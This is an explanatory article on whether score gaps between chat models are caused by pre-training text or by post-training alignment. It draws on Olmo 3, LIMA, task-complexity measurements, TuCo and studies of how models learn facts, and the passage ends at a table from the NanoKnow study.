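# Attributing benchmark gaps between chat models to pre-training data or to post-training alignment

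## Two training stages, two kinds of benchmark and the question of cause

A chat model is a language model that answers questions and carries out requests in conversation. Developers make one in two main steps. They first train a neural network to continue text, using a very large collection mostly from the web, and then train it on much less data to behave as an assistant. Two chat models with the same number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights, and the usual measure of its size) often get quite different scores on the same tests. Developers commonly attribute such a gap to the text used in the first step or to a broad alignment programme in the second, often without having run an experiment that could distinguish between the two explanations. The explanation a team accepts affects whether it spends its money on more and better text or on instructions and ratings.

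### How a chat model is made

Most developers do not release their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models along with the finished models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built the models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

Pre-training comes first and takes most of the computing. The network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and training adjusts its weights to make the true next token more probable. For Olmo 3, web pages made up 76 per cent of this text and academic PDFs 14 per cent, with code and mathematics supplying nearly all the rest. Wikipedia and Wikibooks made up 0.04 per cent. The resulting base model holds a great deal of information, but it may follow a user's question with another question, since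 lists of questions are common on the web.

Mid-training keeps the pre-training objective but changes the text. The Olmo team used 100 billion tokens of its best-rated web pages, machine-written mathematics, code, and questions with answers. It then trained the smaller model on another 50 billion tokens, and the larger one on another 100 billion, so that they could handle longer documents. Researchers usually count all of this as late pre-training and still call the result a base model.

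Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, usually by three methods in sequence. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers to sample requests. Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before answering, learned from about 2.3 million such answers. In preference optimisation, the model learns from pairs of answers to the same request, and training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. This doesn't require people to state preferences. For Olmo 3 Think, the better answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen 3 series and the worse ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same series. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Olmo 3 Think trained this way on about 105,000 prompts covering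 mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) gives token totals for the smaller Olmo 3 and for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model from Hugging Face.

| Stage | Olmo 3 7B | SmolLM3 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 5.93 trillion | 8 trillion |
| Mid-training, including long documents | 150 billion | 3.2 trillion |
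| Post-training | 45 billion | 37.5 billion |

Post-training accounts for less than one per cent of the tokens in both cases, but a stage's share of the tokens is a poor guide to its effect. Olmo 3's 100 billion tokens of mid-training were under two per cent of the total for the 7B model, and they raised its average on a group of mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8. People also use the word "mid-training" loosely, for amounts that differ by a factor of twenty in the middle row.

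### Exams, short answers and open-ended requests

Knowledge-heavy benchmarks mainly test factual knowledge. The best known, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. One question asks for the GDP per capita of the United States in 1850, in 2011 prices, and offers about $300, $3,000, $8,000 or $15,000 as answers. In *Lecture 12* of a course on post-training, Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, calls this question "internet trivia more than intelligence" but adds that MMLU tracked knowledge from pre-training well.

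Testers score such an item in two ways. They usually show a base model a few solved questions before the new one and compare the probabilities it assigns to the four letters, so the model does not have to write anything. They let a chat model write an answer, often with some reasoning, and a program extracts the letter. The second method has been standard for post-trained models since about 2024. It can fail for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. Lambert notes that a format mismatch can take a model from 60 per cent to nearly zero. An MMLU score for a base model therefore does not measure quite the same thing as a score for the chat model made from it.

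Open-ended benchmarks have no answer key. One item in MT-Bench asks for a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then for a rewrite with every sentence beginning with the letter A. A strong language model, acting as judge, scores each answer out of ten. In AlpacaEval the judge compares the answer with one from a reference model, and in Chatbot Arena members of the public choose between two anonymous answers. Judges favor certain qualities, such as length, which can produce a gap that neither training stage explains in the intended sense. Scores are also noisier than on benchmarks with an answer key. When Ettinger and colleagues ran 14 models three times each, the typical standard deviation was 0.2 points on MMLU and 1.2 on AlpacaEval.

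Knowledge-heavy benchmarks include both exam questions and short-answer recall, which measure different things. The GDP question comes with four options, so the model only has to find one of them more plausible than the others, and blind guessing is right a quarter of the time. Short-answer tests such as TriviaQA, PopQA and SimpleQA give no options, so the model has to produce the answer itself.

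The Olmo team could compare the two formats directly because it converted several short-answer tests to multiple choice, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write wrong options for the original questions. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, the base models Olmo 3 32B, Qwen 2.5 32B and ByteDance's Seed 36B score 78.0, 79.9 and 81.4 with options. Without options, they score 49.0, 39.3 and 30.7, so the same questions rank the models' knowledge in the opposite order.

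Missing knowledge explains only part of that drop. The scoring program compares the model's words with a list of accepted answers, and the list is often incomplete. Google's Gemma 3 27B scores 95.8 on the multiple-choice form of CoQA and 12.4 on the original, although CoQA supplies the passage the questions are about. Short-answer questions therefore test both recall and the habit of answering briefly in the expected words.

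Training data can also raise MMLU scores without a visible gain in recall. In a small experiment, the Olmo team rewrote discussions from academic Reddit forums as multiple-choice questions and trained on an equal mix of these questions and web text. MMLU was 58.8, compared with 55.6 after training on web text alone, while the average on a group of tests that includes the short-answer ones was 52.5, compared with 53.4.

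### What each explanation predicts

The pre-training explanation is that model A outscores model B because A's base model learned from more text, or from text better suited to the test. The alignment explanation is that A outscores B because A went through general-purpose alignment, while B went through narrower alignment or none. General-purpose alignment is post-training on broad instruction and preference data, meant to make a model helpful across all requests.

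| Benchmark | If pre-training text is the cause | If general-purpose alignment is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | The gap already separates the base models and survives when both get the same post-training | The base models are about level; a modest gap may open later, if one chat model has learned to answer in the required form |
| Short-answer recall | A gap at least as clear, and widest on rare facts | Little or no gap, since alignment data carry few new facts |
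| Open-ended requests | A small gap, mostly on requests that turn on facts | A large gap, which closes when both base models get the same post-training |

A stronger form of the pre-training explanation is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities come "almost entirely" from pre-training, and that alignment teaches format and style. On that view, a large difference in the quality of open-ended answers could also come from the base models, provided both had passable post-training. A stronger form of the post-training explanation holds that alignment draws out knowledge that a base model has but fails to use, so differences in alignment could also produce a wide gap on exams.

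If the strong forms of both explanations are allowed, either one can fit almost any pair of final scores. Researchers can still distinguish them by checking at which stage the gap appears, and whether it persists when either the pre-training data or the post-training alignment changes while the other stays fixed.

### The LLaMA report of 2023

One early explanation that nobody tested concerns Meta's first LLaMA models. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, reported that their 65-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4 per cent on MMLU, compared with 67.5 for Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and 69.3 for PaLM, a much larger Google model. They offered "a potential explanation": their pre-training text included only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while the rival models had trained on up to 2 terabytes of books. They added that the same difference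 might explain why Gopher, another DeepMind model with access to those books, beat GPT-3 on MMLU but only matched it on other benchmarks.

The wording was careful, but a test would have required a second LLaMA, trained on more books and otherwise identical, and the report doesn't include one.

Other results in the report fit the idea poorly. On TriviaQA, LLaMA scored 68.2 to Chinchilla's 55.4 with no worked examples in the prompt, and 73.0 to 64.6 with 64 of them. It also led on Natural Questions. If the extra books had given Chinchilla more general knowledge, they should have helped it on these benchmarks too. Perhaps books and papers help more narrowly, by teaching the academic material that MMLU tests and trivia questions do not.

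In a single side experiment, Touvron and colleagues post-trained the 65B model by briefly fine-tuning it on instructions, and its MMLU score rose to 68.9. The gain of 5.5 points was larger than the 4.1-point deficit against Chinchilla, with no change to the pre-training text. This does not refute the book explanation either, because Chinchilla had received no such tuning. Two versions of PaLM with 62 billion parameters gained 4.5 and 3.3 points from similar treatment, so a tuned Chinchilla might well have moved ahead again. The published evidence gives little reason to think the books mattered, though they may have.

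The habit continued after LLaMA. Ettinger and colleagues observe that the smaller Olmo 3 Think model trails Qwen 3 on knowledge tasks. They think the main reason is that Alibaba trained its small models by distillation, on the outputs of its largest model, but they report no experiment to test this. In their results, Olmo 3 Think trails Qwen 3 8B by 7.6 points on MMLU (77.8 against 85.4) but by only 0.6 on PopQA (23.7 against 24.3), so if distillation helped, it seems to have helped much more with exams than with recalling facts.

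### Why two finished models cannot decide it

The gap between two finished chat models, A and B, on a benchmark reflects at least two differences, one in their base models and one in their post-training recipes. A recipe may also work well on one base model and poorly on another, in which case part of the gap comes from the combination of the two. Separating these effects would require building models that do not exist, such as A's base model with B's post-training.

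Two generations of 7B chat models from one developer show how hard it is to attribute a benchmark gap to one training stage. From OLMo 2 Instruct to Olmo 3 Instruct, the MMLU score rose from 61.6 to 69.1 and the AlpacaEval score from 18.3 to 40.9, while PopQA fell from 25.5 to 14.1. Between the two releases, the developer increased pre-training from about 4 trillion to 5.9 trillion tokens, added a new collection of PDFs, redesigned mid-training and overhauled its post-training data. We cannot tell from the final scores which stage caused any of the three score changes.

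The intermediate versions help a little, at least with PopQA. The new base model already scored lower than the old one on short-answer Jeopardy questions, 60.4 against 70.8, and the Olmo team attributes a slight decline in general knowledge to its emphasis on science and mathematics text, which points to pre-training. But Olmo 3 Instruct's PopQA score also fell from 20.7 before reinforcement learning to 14.1 after it, which points to post-training. Both stages seem to have contributed, though few developers release enough for outsiders to make even this limited assessment.

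Matching models by parameter count does not help much, because equal size leaves most of pre-training free to vary:

- The number of tokens. Olmo 3 Think 32B and Qwen 3 32B are the same size, but Qwen 3 trained on roughly six times as many. Alibaba has not released a base model for Qwen 3 32B, so nobody outside can check where the two stood before post-training.
- Filtering. The Olmo team started from 252.6 billion web documents. Rules against spam, foreign languages and garbled text cut these to 38.8 billion, and the removal of duplicates left 9.7 billion. Another team could start from the same crawl and keep quite different pages.
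- Repetition. A token count includes text that the model has seen before. Olmo 3's pool of mathematical web pages held 34 billion tokens and contributed 152 billion to training, an average of more than four passes. For ordinary web pages the team discarded the lowest-rated text and repeated the best up to seven times.
- Synthetic text from stronger models. GPT-4o mini wrote the Reddit exam questions, and Qwen models rewrote mathematics pages and wrote reading-comprehension questions. Some of what Olmo 3 learned before its own post-training is thus a product of other companies' post-training.
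- Mid-training, whose size and contents many developers do not report.

The measurements are also uncertain. Lambert notes that each laboratory tests with its own prompts, formats and software, and that none discloses which public benchmarks it held out and which it used to steer development. A developer who chooses training data with a benchmark in mind can create a gap that reflects neither broader knowledge nor better alignment. Lambert treats a difference of about one point between scores in two press releases as noise.

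### Instruction data inside mid-training

All of the above assumes that one can say where pre-training stops, which is no longer clear in recent models. Olmo 3's mid-training mixture contained about 6 billion tokens of instructions with answers and about 8 billion of worked reasoning from other models. Together, these equal nearly a third of the number of tokens in its post-training. Some of this data came from Tülu 3, a dataset the institute assembled for supervised fine-tuning in 2024.

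These data change the base model's scores before any post-training begins. In a trial with an earlier version of the mixture, the Olmo team trained once with the instruction and reasoning data and once without, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The base model trained with the data scored higher in every group of tests, by 1.3 points on science exams, 1.7 on other exams, 1.4 on short-answer tests and 5.6 on mathematics. A chart of base models would attribute those gains to pre-training, though they came from the kind of data people normally call alignment data.

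The overlap also extends to the web text. To rate pages for quality, the team trained a classifier whose examples of good text included the chat datasets UltraChat and WildChat, so a page's resemblance to a conversation with an assistant affected whether Olmo 3 was trained on it, and how often.

A comparison of base models therefore does not isolate the effect of web text, and swapping one base model for another may also swap some instruction training. Partly to avoid a similar problem, Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer and chat data out of the main pre-training stage, because such data have an "outsized impact on evaluation results" and could have confounded their tests of every other source.

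## How much information post-training adds to a base model

Because post-training is such a small share of a chat model's training, many researchers have concluded that it adds little beyond conversational style. Since 2023, several groups have tried to measure what it adds, first in training examples, then in trained parameters, and most recently in bits. The amounts are often surprisingly small, but a small number of bits can still change a benchmark score substantially.

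### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (2023). A base model can continue text in the style of a forum, a novel or a manual, and they hypothesized that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". From this they predicted that a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

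"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 requests with answers, about 750,000 tokens, and used no preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote most of the rest in a uniform tone. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other chatbots on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's on 43 per cent of the prompts, Claude's on 46, Bard's on 58 and that of OpenAI's DaVinci003 on 65.

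LIMA was compared with GPT-4, Claude and Bard as they were in April 2023, so the result is dated. The comparison also can't separate the effects of pre-training and post-training, because each of those chatbots had its own base model. The only rival that shared LIMA's base model was a version of LLaMA 65B that the team had fine-tuned on the 52,000 instructions of the Alpaca dataset. People tended to prefer LIMA. That is good evidence that 1,000 well-chosen examples can beat 52,000 others, but it hardly shows that the choice of post-training data has little effect. In separate experiments, ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of a 7B model's answers. The grades stayed flat when the number of training examples increased 16-fold, but rose by half a point on a six-point scale when the examples were filtered for quality and style.

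Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) objected in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that this evidence came almost entirely from chat. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy P rose with the number of fine-tuning examples D roughly as P ∝ D^(1/b), with b fitted to each model and task, so each doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by about the same factor. The better base model stayed ahead at every amount of data.

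GPT-4o also labelled the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept decreasing up to the full training set.

Lambert made a similar argument in 2025 in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He wrote that a few thousand examples can substantially change scores on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena but don't always help on harder tasks. He rejected the word "superficial" because reinforcement learning on mathematics can teach a base model to reason at length and raise its scores on a range of reasoning tests.

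Yet Lambert accepts much of the view that post-training extracts and amplifies behaviour latent in the base model. He cites the Allen Institute's OLMoE, whose chat version rose from an average score of 35 to 48 with most of its pre-training unchanged. But he counts mid-training as part of post-training, so some of that gain may come from what most researchers call late pre-training.

### Task complexity

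Part of this dispute was about words. Neither side had fixed how good a performance has to be, or how much training counts as a little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to settle both with definitions from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that does a job. They proceed in five steps:

1. A task T consists of possible inputs, possible outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs and a scoring rule. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and the rule gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
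2. A program's score is the average it can expect on inputs drawn from that distribution. For mathematics, this is the share of problems it gets right.
3. The task complexity C(T, δ) is the length in bits of the shortest self-contained program that scores at least δ. For 90 per cent on word problems it is presumably very high, since the program has to cope with English as well as arithmetic.
4. The conditional complexity C(T, δ | θ) is the same length when the program may also use a model's weights θ free of charge.
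5. The information that the model holds about the task at that score is the difference, I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ).

The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks need a long program without a pre-trained model but only a short one with it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled cut-off for "short", so they report the whole curve of score against program length.

Two bounds follow from the definitions. Free access to a model's weights cannot make a task more complex, because a program can ignore them. The information the model holds about a task cannot exceed the length of the shortest description of its weights by more than a constant, because a program without free access could include that description and then do what the program with access does.

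No algorithm can compute these complexities in general. If a researcher finds a 10,000-bit program that reaches a given score, the conditional complexity is at most 10,000 bits, but a shorter program may exist. The experiments therefore give only an upper bound on how much information must be added to a base model. The first term of the difference is even harder to measure, because it requires the shortest program that does mathematics without any language model. Nobody has measured I, the information the base model contributes.

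### Sizing a program in bits

The team built three kinds of program:

- Data programs contain training examples. They fine-tune the model on the examples and then answer the test questions. The model itself compresses the examples by arithmetic coding, which spends few bits on tokens that the model finds predictable: one bit for a token with probability 1/2, ten bits for one with probability 1/1,024.
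- Adapter programs contain small matrices that modify the frozen weights, a technique called LoRA. Their size is the number of trained values times 16 bits, or fewer bits where training also chooses the precision.
- Prompt programs leave the weights alone and contain a compressed prompt with worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task.

The Python script adds between about 2,000 and 8,000 bits. The count excludes software libraries and the search for the program. It includes an adapter that the team trained on 395,000 mathematics examples, but only at its final size, so a short program can take a lot of training to find. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) uses a different measure, which counts the generalisable information that a model absorbs from the data as its loss falls.

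### What short programs achieved

The base models were SmolLM3 3B and both sizes of Olmo 3, taken at the end of the main pre-training stage. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems; English-to-French translation, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation; and IFEval, which checks mechanically whether an answer follows rules such as "use only lowercase". With only a minimal prompt, the three models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the GSM8K problems.

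| Base model and task | Program length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, translation | 3,992 bits (0.5 kilobytes) | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 |
| Olmo 3 32B, mathematics | 4,358 bits (0.5 kilobytes) | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B, mathematics | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, mathematics | 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes) | 67.6%, its best |
| Olmo 3 7B, instruction following | 25 million bits (3 megabytes) | 68.5%, its best |
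| SmolLM3 3B, mathematics | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4%, its best |

The 151-kilobyte program is about as large as an ordinary ImageNet photograph, while pre-training used terabytes of text. In the last row, by contrast, the best program for SmolLM3 was about as long as a complete new set of weights, since three billion weights at 16 bits each come to about 50 billion bits. At least among the programs the team tried, that adaptation was not superficial at its highest score.

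Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the measurements on mathematics and instruction following with two other versions of the smaller models, one with random weights and one after post-training. Starting from random weights, Olmo 3 7B scored at most 1.1 per cent on mathematics and 26.6 on instruction following, whatever the program. Pre-training raised those maximums to the 67.6 and 68.5 in the table. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference because the model was already close to its best score. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4 to 82.8 on mathematics and from 49.6 to 70.5 on instruction following.

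The comparison may overstate the effect of post-training for two reasons. As the team points out, both developers had included data made for GSM8K and IFEval in their post-training, so the models had in effect been trained for these tests. The pre-trained versions also date from before mid-training, which greatly improved Olmo 3's mathematics, so some of the improvement the team credits to post-training probably came from mid-training.

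### How both camps can be right

A half-kilobyte program brings Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 per cent on mathematics, and the next six points take about 275 times as many bits. Even the longest programs brought no substantial gain beyond 78.4 per cent. The early gains are consistent with Zhou and colleagues' view that adaptation is superficial, while the later ones are consistent with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that scores keep rising with more post-training. On this reading, pre-training brings a score within reach, and post-training reduces the information needed to reach it.

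The same benchmark gap can therefore come from either pre-training or post-training. Suppose two base models could both reach 75 per cent given the right half-megabyte program, but only one developer's post-training supplies the equivalent. The finished models will then score very differently because of post-training. If one of the base models cannot reach 75 per cent with any program of practical length, the same gap comes from pre-training.

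Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call the behaviours that a model can produce within a practical budget its "accessible support". They define elicitation as post-training that makes those behaviours more likely, and creation as post-training that brings new ones within reach. The usual form of reinforcement learning includes a penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one. The best solution then multiplies the old probability of each answer by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

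Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer 1,000 times as often as the right one, and the right answer earns one more unit of reward. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the right answer by e^10, or about 22,000, which makes it 22 times as likely as the wrong one. On a test that takes one answer per question, accuracy would rise from near zero to near perfect, even though the base model could already produce the right answer. The final score therefore can't show whether post-training created an ability or elicited one the base model already had. Sampling the base model many times on each question, to see whether the right answer ever appears, gives better evidence.

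### Copying alignment into the last layer

Another way to measure the superficial part is to restrict where in the network the change may occur. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, using a base model and its aligned version, mainly Llama 2 and Llama 2-Chat. They froze the base model except for its final linear layer, which converts the last internal state into scores for the possible next tokens. They trained a correction to that layer to match the aligned model's next-token probabilities as closely as possible. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever this correction could reproduce.

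| | Base | Base with corrected last layer | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM, Llama 2 7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 |
| GSM, Llama 2 13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 2 7B | 34 | 66 | 68 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 2 13B | 23 | 55 | 71 |

With the correction, the models gave no toxic or harmful answers in the tests. The correction recovered 58 per cent of the aligned models' gain on mathematics and 78 per cent on TruthfulQA, which tests whether answers are both true and informative. In one example, the corrected model set out a bakery bill step by step, as the aligned model did, but wrongly added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

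The share on mathematics varies across models. By the same calculation, it was about a quarter for Mistral 7B and under 40 per cent for a 3B Qwen model. The TruthfulQA figures rest on only 100 questions, but a correction that changes none of the model's internal computations nearly doubled the 7B model's score on this test of factual answers. This suggests that the base model had much of the information but was not expressing it.

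But shallow changes need not be small. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues trained only the output layer of Olmo 3 7B, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than the best they had found. A change in how a model expresses its knowledge can also occur outside the last layer. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether six base models and their post-trained versions could judge if statements were true, including statements with a negation. A simple classifier that read the models' internal states could tell true from false almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models did not reflect this information. Post-training corrected the answers, mostly through weights in the middle layers. On another task, deciding whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the models' answers worse on average. Post-training can thus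 improve or worsen how a model uses the information it represents while that information stays much the same.

### Fine-tuning's share in a single response

All these methods average over a benchmark. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how much fine-tuning contributes to one response. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all chat models, each layer adds its output to a running internal state. Nuti and colleagues feed the state of the chat model at each layer to the matching layer of its base model as well. The base layer's output is the pre-training component, and the difference between the two outputs is the fine-tuning component. They sum each component over all layers at the last token of the prompt and define

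TuCo = ‖fine-tuning sum‖ / (‖pre-training sum‖ + ‖fine-tuning sum‖),

where the bars stand for the size of a vector. The value is 0 if fine-tuning changed nothing and approaches 1 as its contribution swamps the rest.

As a check, the team compared chat prompts with web text. TuCo was higher on chat and separated the two well in eight of nine models. The team also multiplied the fine-tuning component by factors from 0.75 to 1.25. Choosing the best factor for each MMLU subject raised average accuracy by 1.0 to 2.7 points, depending on the model. Choosing factors to reduce agreement with statements about personality, politics and religion lowered it by 3 to 25 points. These results fit only loosely with the idea that fine-tuning matters less for exam knowledge than for opinions and manner, because the team did not look for the factors that would hurt MMLU accuracy most.

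TuCo measures the size of post-training's contribution to an answer, and a large contribution may make the answer better or worse. It also requires access to the base model, which many developers do not release.

### Small updates and large effects

Even an update much smaller than a few kilobytes can change a benchmark score substantially. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 parameters, or 26 bytes, on top of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's GSM8K score rose from 76 to 91 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning of the same number of parameters raised it to only 83 per cent.

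The starting model had already gone through post-training, so 26 bytes is not a measure of how much information it takes to make a chat model. The starting score is also uncertain. In a second set-up, the same model scored 88.2 before the extra training and 91.8 after, so a good part of the first gain may have come from prompting and answer format. In that set-up, training 13 numbers still raised the average over six mathematics tests from 40.3 to 50.1.

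A little data has just as clear an effect on open-ended requests. Zhou and colleagues held ten conversations with LIMA and rated 45.2 per cent of its replies excellent. When they added 30 sample dialogues to the 1,000 examples and trained again from the base model, the share rose to 76.1 per cent. Training cut texts off at 2,048 tokens, so the dialogues came to about 61,000 tokens at most, or roughly 15 to 23 kilobytes at two or three bits a token. The researchers graded these few conversations themselves, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

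A model can also make this kind of gain while performing poorly on the task itself. Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and, separately, on 1,000 GSM8K problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7 per cent of the test problems, and the GSM8K model solved 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to those same problems, it preferred the LIMA model's in 84.4 per cent of cases and the GSM8K model's in 0.24 per cent. Fine-tuning on a small amount of data can thus produce a large lead because judges prefer a chatbot's style.

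The number of bits that fine-tuning adds depends on the base model as well as the data. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) trained adapters, compressed them, and recorded the smallest size that kept 90 per cent of the improvement in held-out loss. For the same three datasets, that size differed across seven base models, and so did the ranking of the datasets by size. The size of the improvement did not determine the number of bits either. Compression could even raise a score. An adapter trained on deliberately mismatched explanations cut Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K accuracy from 77.6 to 23.7 per cent, but after heavy compression the same adapter raised it to 82.9 per cent. So a post-training recipe has no fixed information content that one could subtract from a chat model's score to find the base model's part.

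### The missing measurement for facts

Mathematics, translation and obedience to formatting rules do not mainly test factual recall, so the kilobyte figures do not carry over to PopQA, SimpleQA or the factual part of MMLU. There is reason to expect a different curve for such tests, because a program that gives a model 10,000 unrelated facts it lacks has to contain them in some form, and its length must grow with the number of facts. If the base model already holds the facts, a short prompt may be enough to bring them out. The number of bits needed to close a gap on short-answer factual questions would therefore be more informative about pre-training than the number needed for GSM8K, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not include such a task.

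The closest evidence comes from a small experiment by Raghavendra and colleagues. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, the knowledge cutoff of Llama 3 8B, and wrote two questions about each. One asked for a fact directly, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other required a further step, such as naming that artist's father. The base model correctly answered 8 per cent of the direct questions and 12 per cent of the two-step ones. A version fine-tuned to answer in steps answered 32 and 27 per cent. Its fine-tuning data contained nothing later than the cutoff, so the gain must have come from older knowledge or better guessing.

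The team then fine-tuned both versions on the events themselves. Accuracy on the two-step questions rose to 37 per cent for the base model and 55 per cent for the other. (The direct questions were in the training data, so high scores on them show only memorisation.) Fine-tuning can therefore add facts, contrary to the strictest reading of the hypothesis, and earlier post-training affects how well a model uses them. But the researchers chose these 100 facts and taught them one by one, whereas a ten-point gap on PopQA, which has about 14,000 questions, would involve well over a thousand facts.

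## Experiments that change the pre-training text and hold post-training fixed

A direct test of the pre-training explanation needs two base models, B₁ and B₂, that differ only in the amount or kind of text they were trained on. The experimenter uses the same architecture and training settings for both, then puts them through the same post-training recipe, R. If S(B, R) is the score of base model B after recipe R, the experiment measures S(B₁, R) − S(B₂, R). Post-training alone can't explain this difference, though another recipe might make the difference larger or smaller.

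Few teams run these experiments, because each base model needs its own pre-training run. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train on Nvidia H100s. Researchers often reduce the computation by using small models or by reusing the intermediate versions (checkpoints) of a single run.

*LittleLearner* (2026) compares two 5-billion-parameter base models, without post-training, that differ only in the kind of text they were trained on. One was trained on text at roughly the level of an American elementary school, and the other on unfiltered FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. On passages that teachers had ranked by difficulty, the elementary-level model's prediction error rose steadily with difficulty, while the FineWeb-Edu model's stayed comparatively flat. Google's Gemma 2B, trained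 on 2 trillion tokens, had much the same errors as the FineWeb-Edu model, trained on 80 billion. So on this measure, the kind of text mattered far more than a 25-fold difference in its amount. But a model can predict a passage well and still fail to answer questions about it.

### How a model learns and loses a single fact

A high score on a knowledge-heavy benchmark depends on knowing many separate facts, so it helps to know how a model acquires one. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They took checkpoints of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and resumed pre-training on the original data with 120 passages by GPT-4 inserted. The passages described things that do not exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars, so the researchers knew that the facts were new to the model.

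A third of the passages appeared once, a third appeared ten times word for word, and a third appeared ten times in different wordings. After each training step, the team measured the probability the model assigned to the correct ending of sentences about the passage. Some sentences came straight from the passage, some were paraphrases, and some required combining several of its statements.

Each exposure raised the probability almost at once, and the gain began to fade when training returned to other text. Repeated exposures accumulated. If R is the share of the total gain that remains, and t is the number of steps since it peaked after the last exposure, then between two times

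ΔR ≈ −a · log₁₀(t₂/t₁).

For the 7B model after 500 billion tokens, each tenfold increase in t erased 15 to 25 per cent of the original gain (a was between 0.15 and 0.25). Repeating text word for word produced larger gains than paraphrasing it, but those gains usually faded faster, and the two methods ended up at a similar level.

By extending these lines to zero, the team estimated that a 7B model would lose the whole gain after 70 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the checkpoint and the type of sentence. They call this interval the learnability threshold. If a fact recurs less often than that, the model loses the whole gain before the next exposure, so the gains never add up. With a threshold of 100 billion tokens, a corpus the size of Olmo 3 7B's main pre-training set would have to mention a fact about 60 times, evenly spaced.

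That number is very rough. The team followed the forgetting for only about 1,500 steps, or 6 billion tokens, and extrapolated the rest. They also measured probabilities rather than written answers, and expect the threshold to differ between kinds of facts.

One exposure to a fact had about the same immediate effect whether the model had already trained on 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens. Training on more text doesn't seem to make a model quicker at learning facts, so it probably helps by presenting more facts, more often. Cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 128 sequences per training step made the estimated threshold dozens of times shorter. Two developers who train on identical text with different batch sizes could therefore end up with models that differ in factual recall.

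### Whether the corpus contains the answer

The volume of pre-training text is easy to confuse with its coverage. Adding text helps a model answer a given question only if the new text repeats the answer or improves the model more generally.

In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) directly measured how many benchmark questions have answers in a model's pre-training text. They used nanochat, a family of small chat models pre-trained entirely on FineWeb-Edu, and searched that corpus's 97 million documents for answers to questions from Natural Questions and SQuAD, which draws its questions from Wikipedia passages. For each question, they took the 100 best matches from a keyword search and kept those that contained an accepted answer. They then used Qwen3-8B to remove coincidental matches, such as a page that mentions Rihanna but has nothing to do with the Justin Bieber song in the question.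 The remaining documents supported answers to 66.2 per cent of the Natural Questions items and 70.9 per cent of the SQuAD items.

The table gives the percentage of questions that the 1.9-billion-parameter model answered correctly.

| Test | Answer found in corpus | Answer not found |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, from memory | 19.6 | 0.8 |
| SQuAD, from memory | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| SQuAD, with the passage in the prompt | 67.2 | 55.4 |

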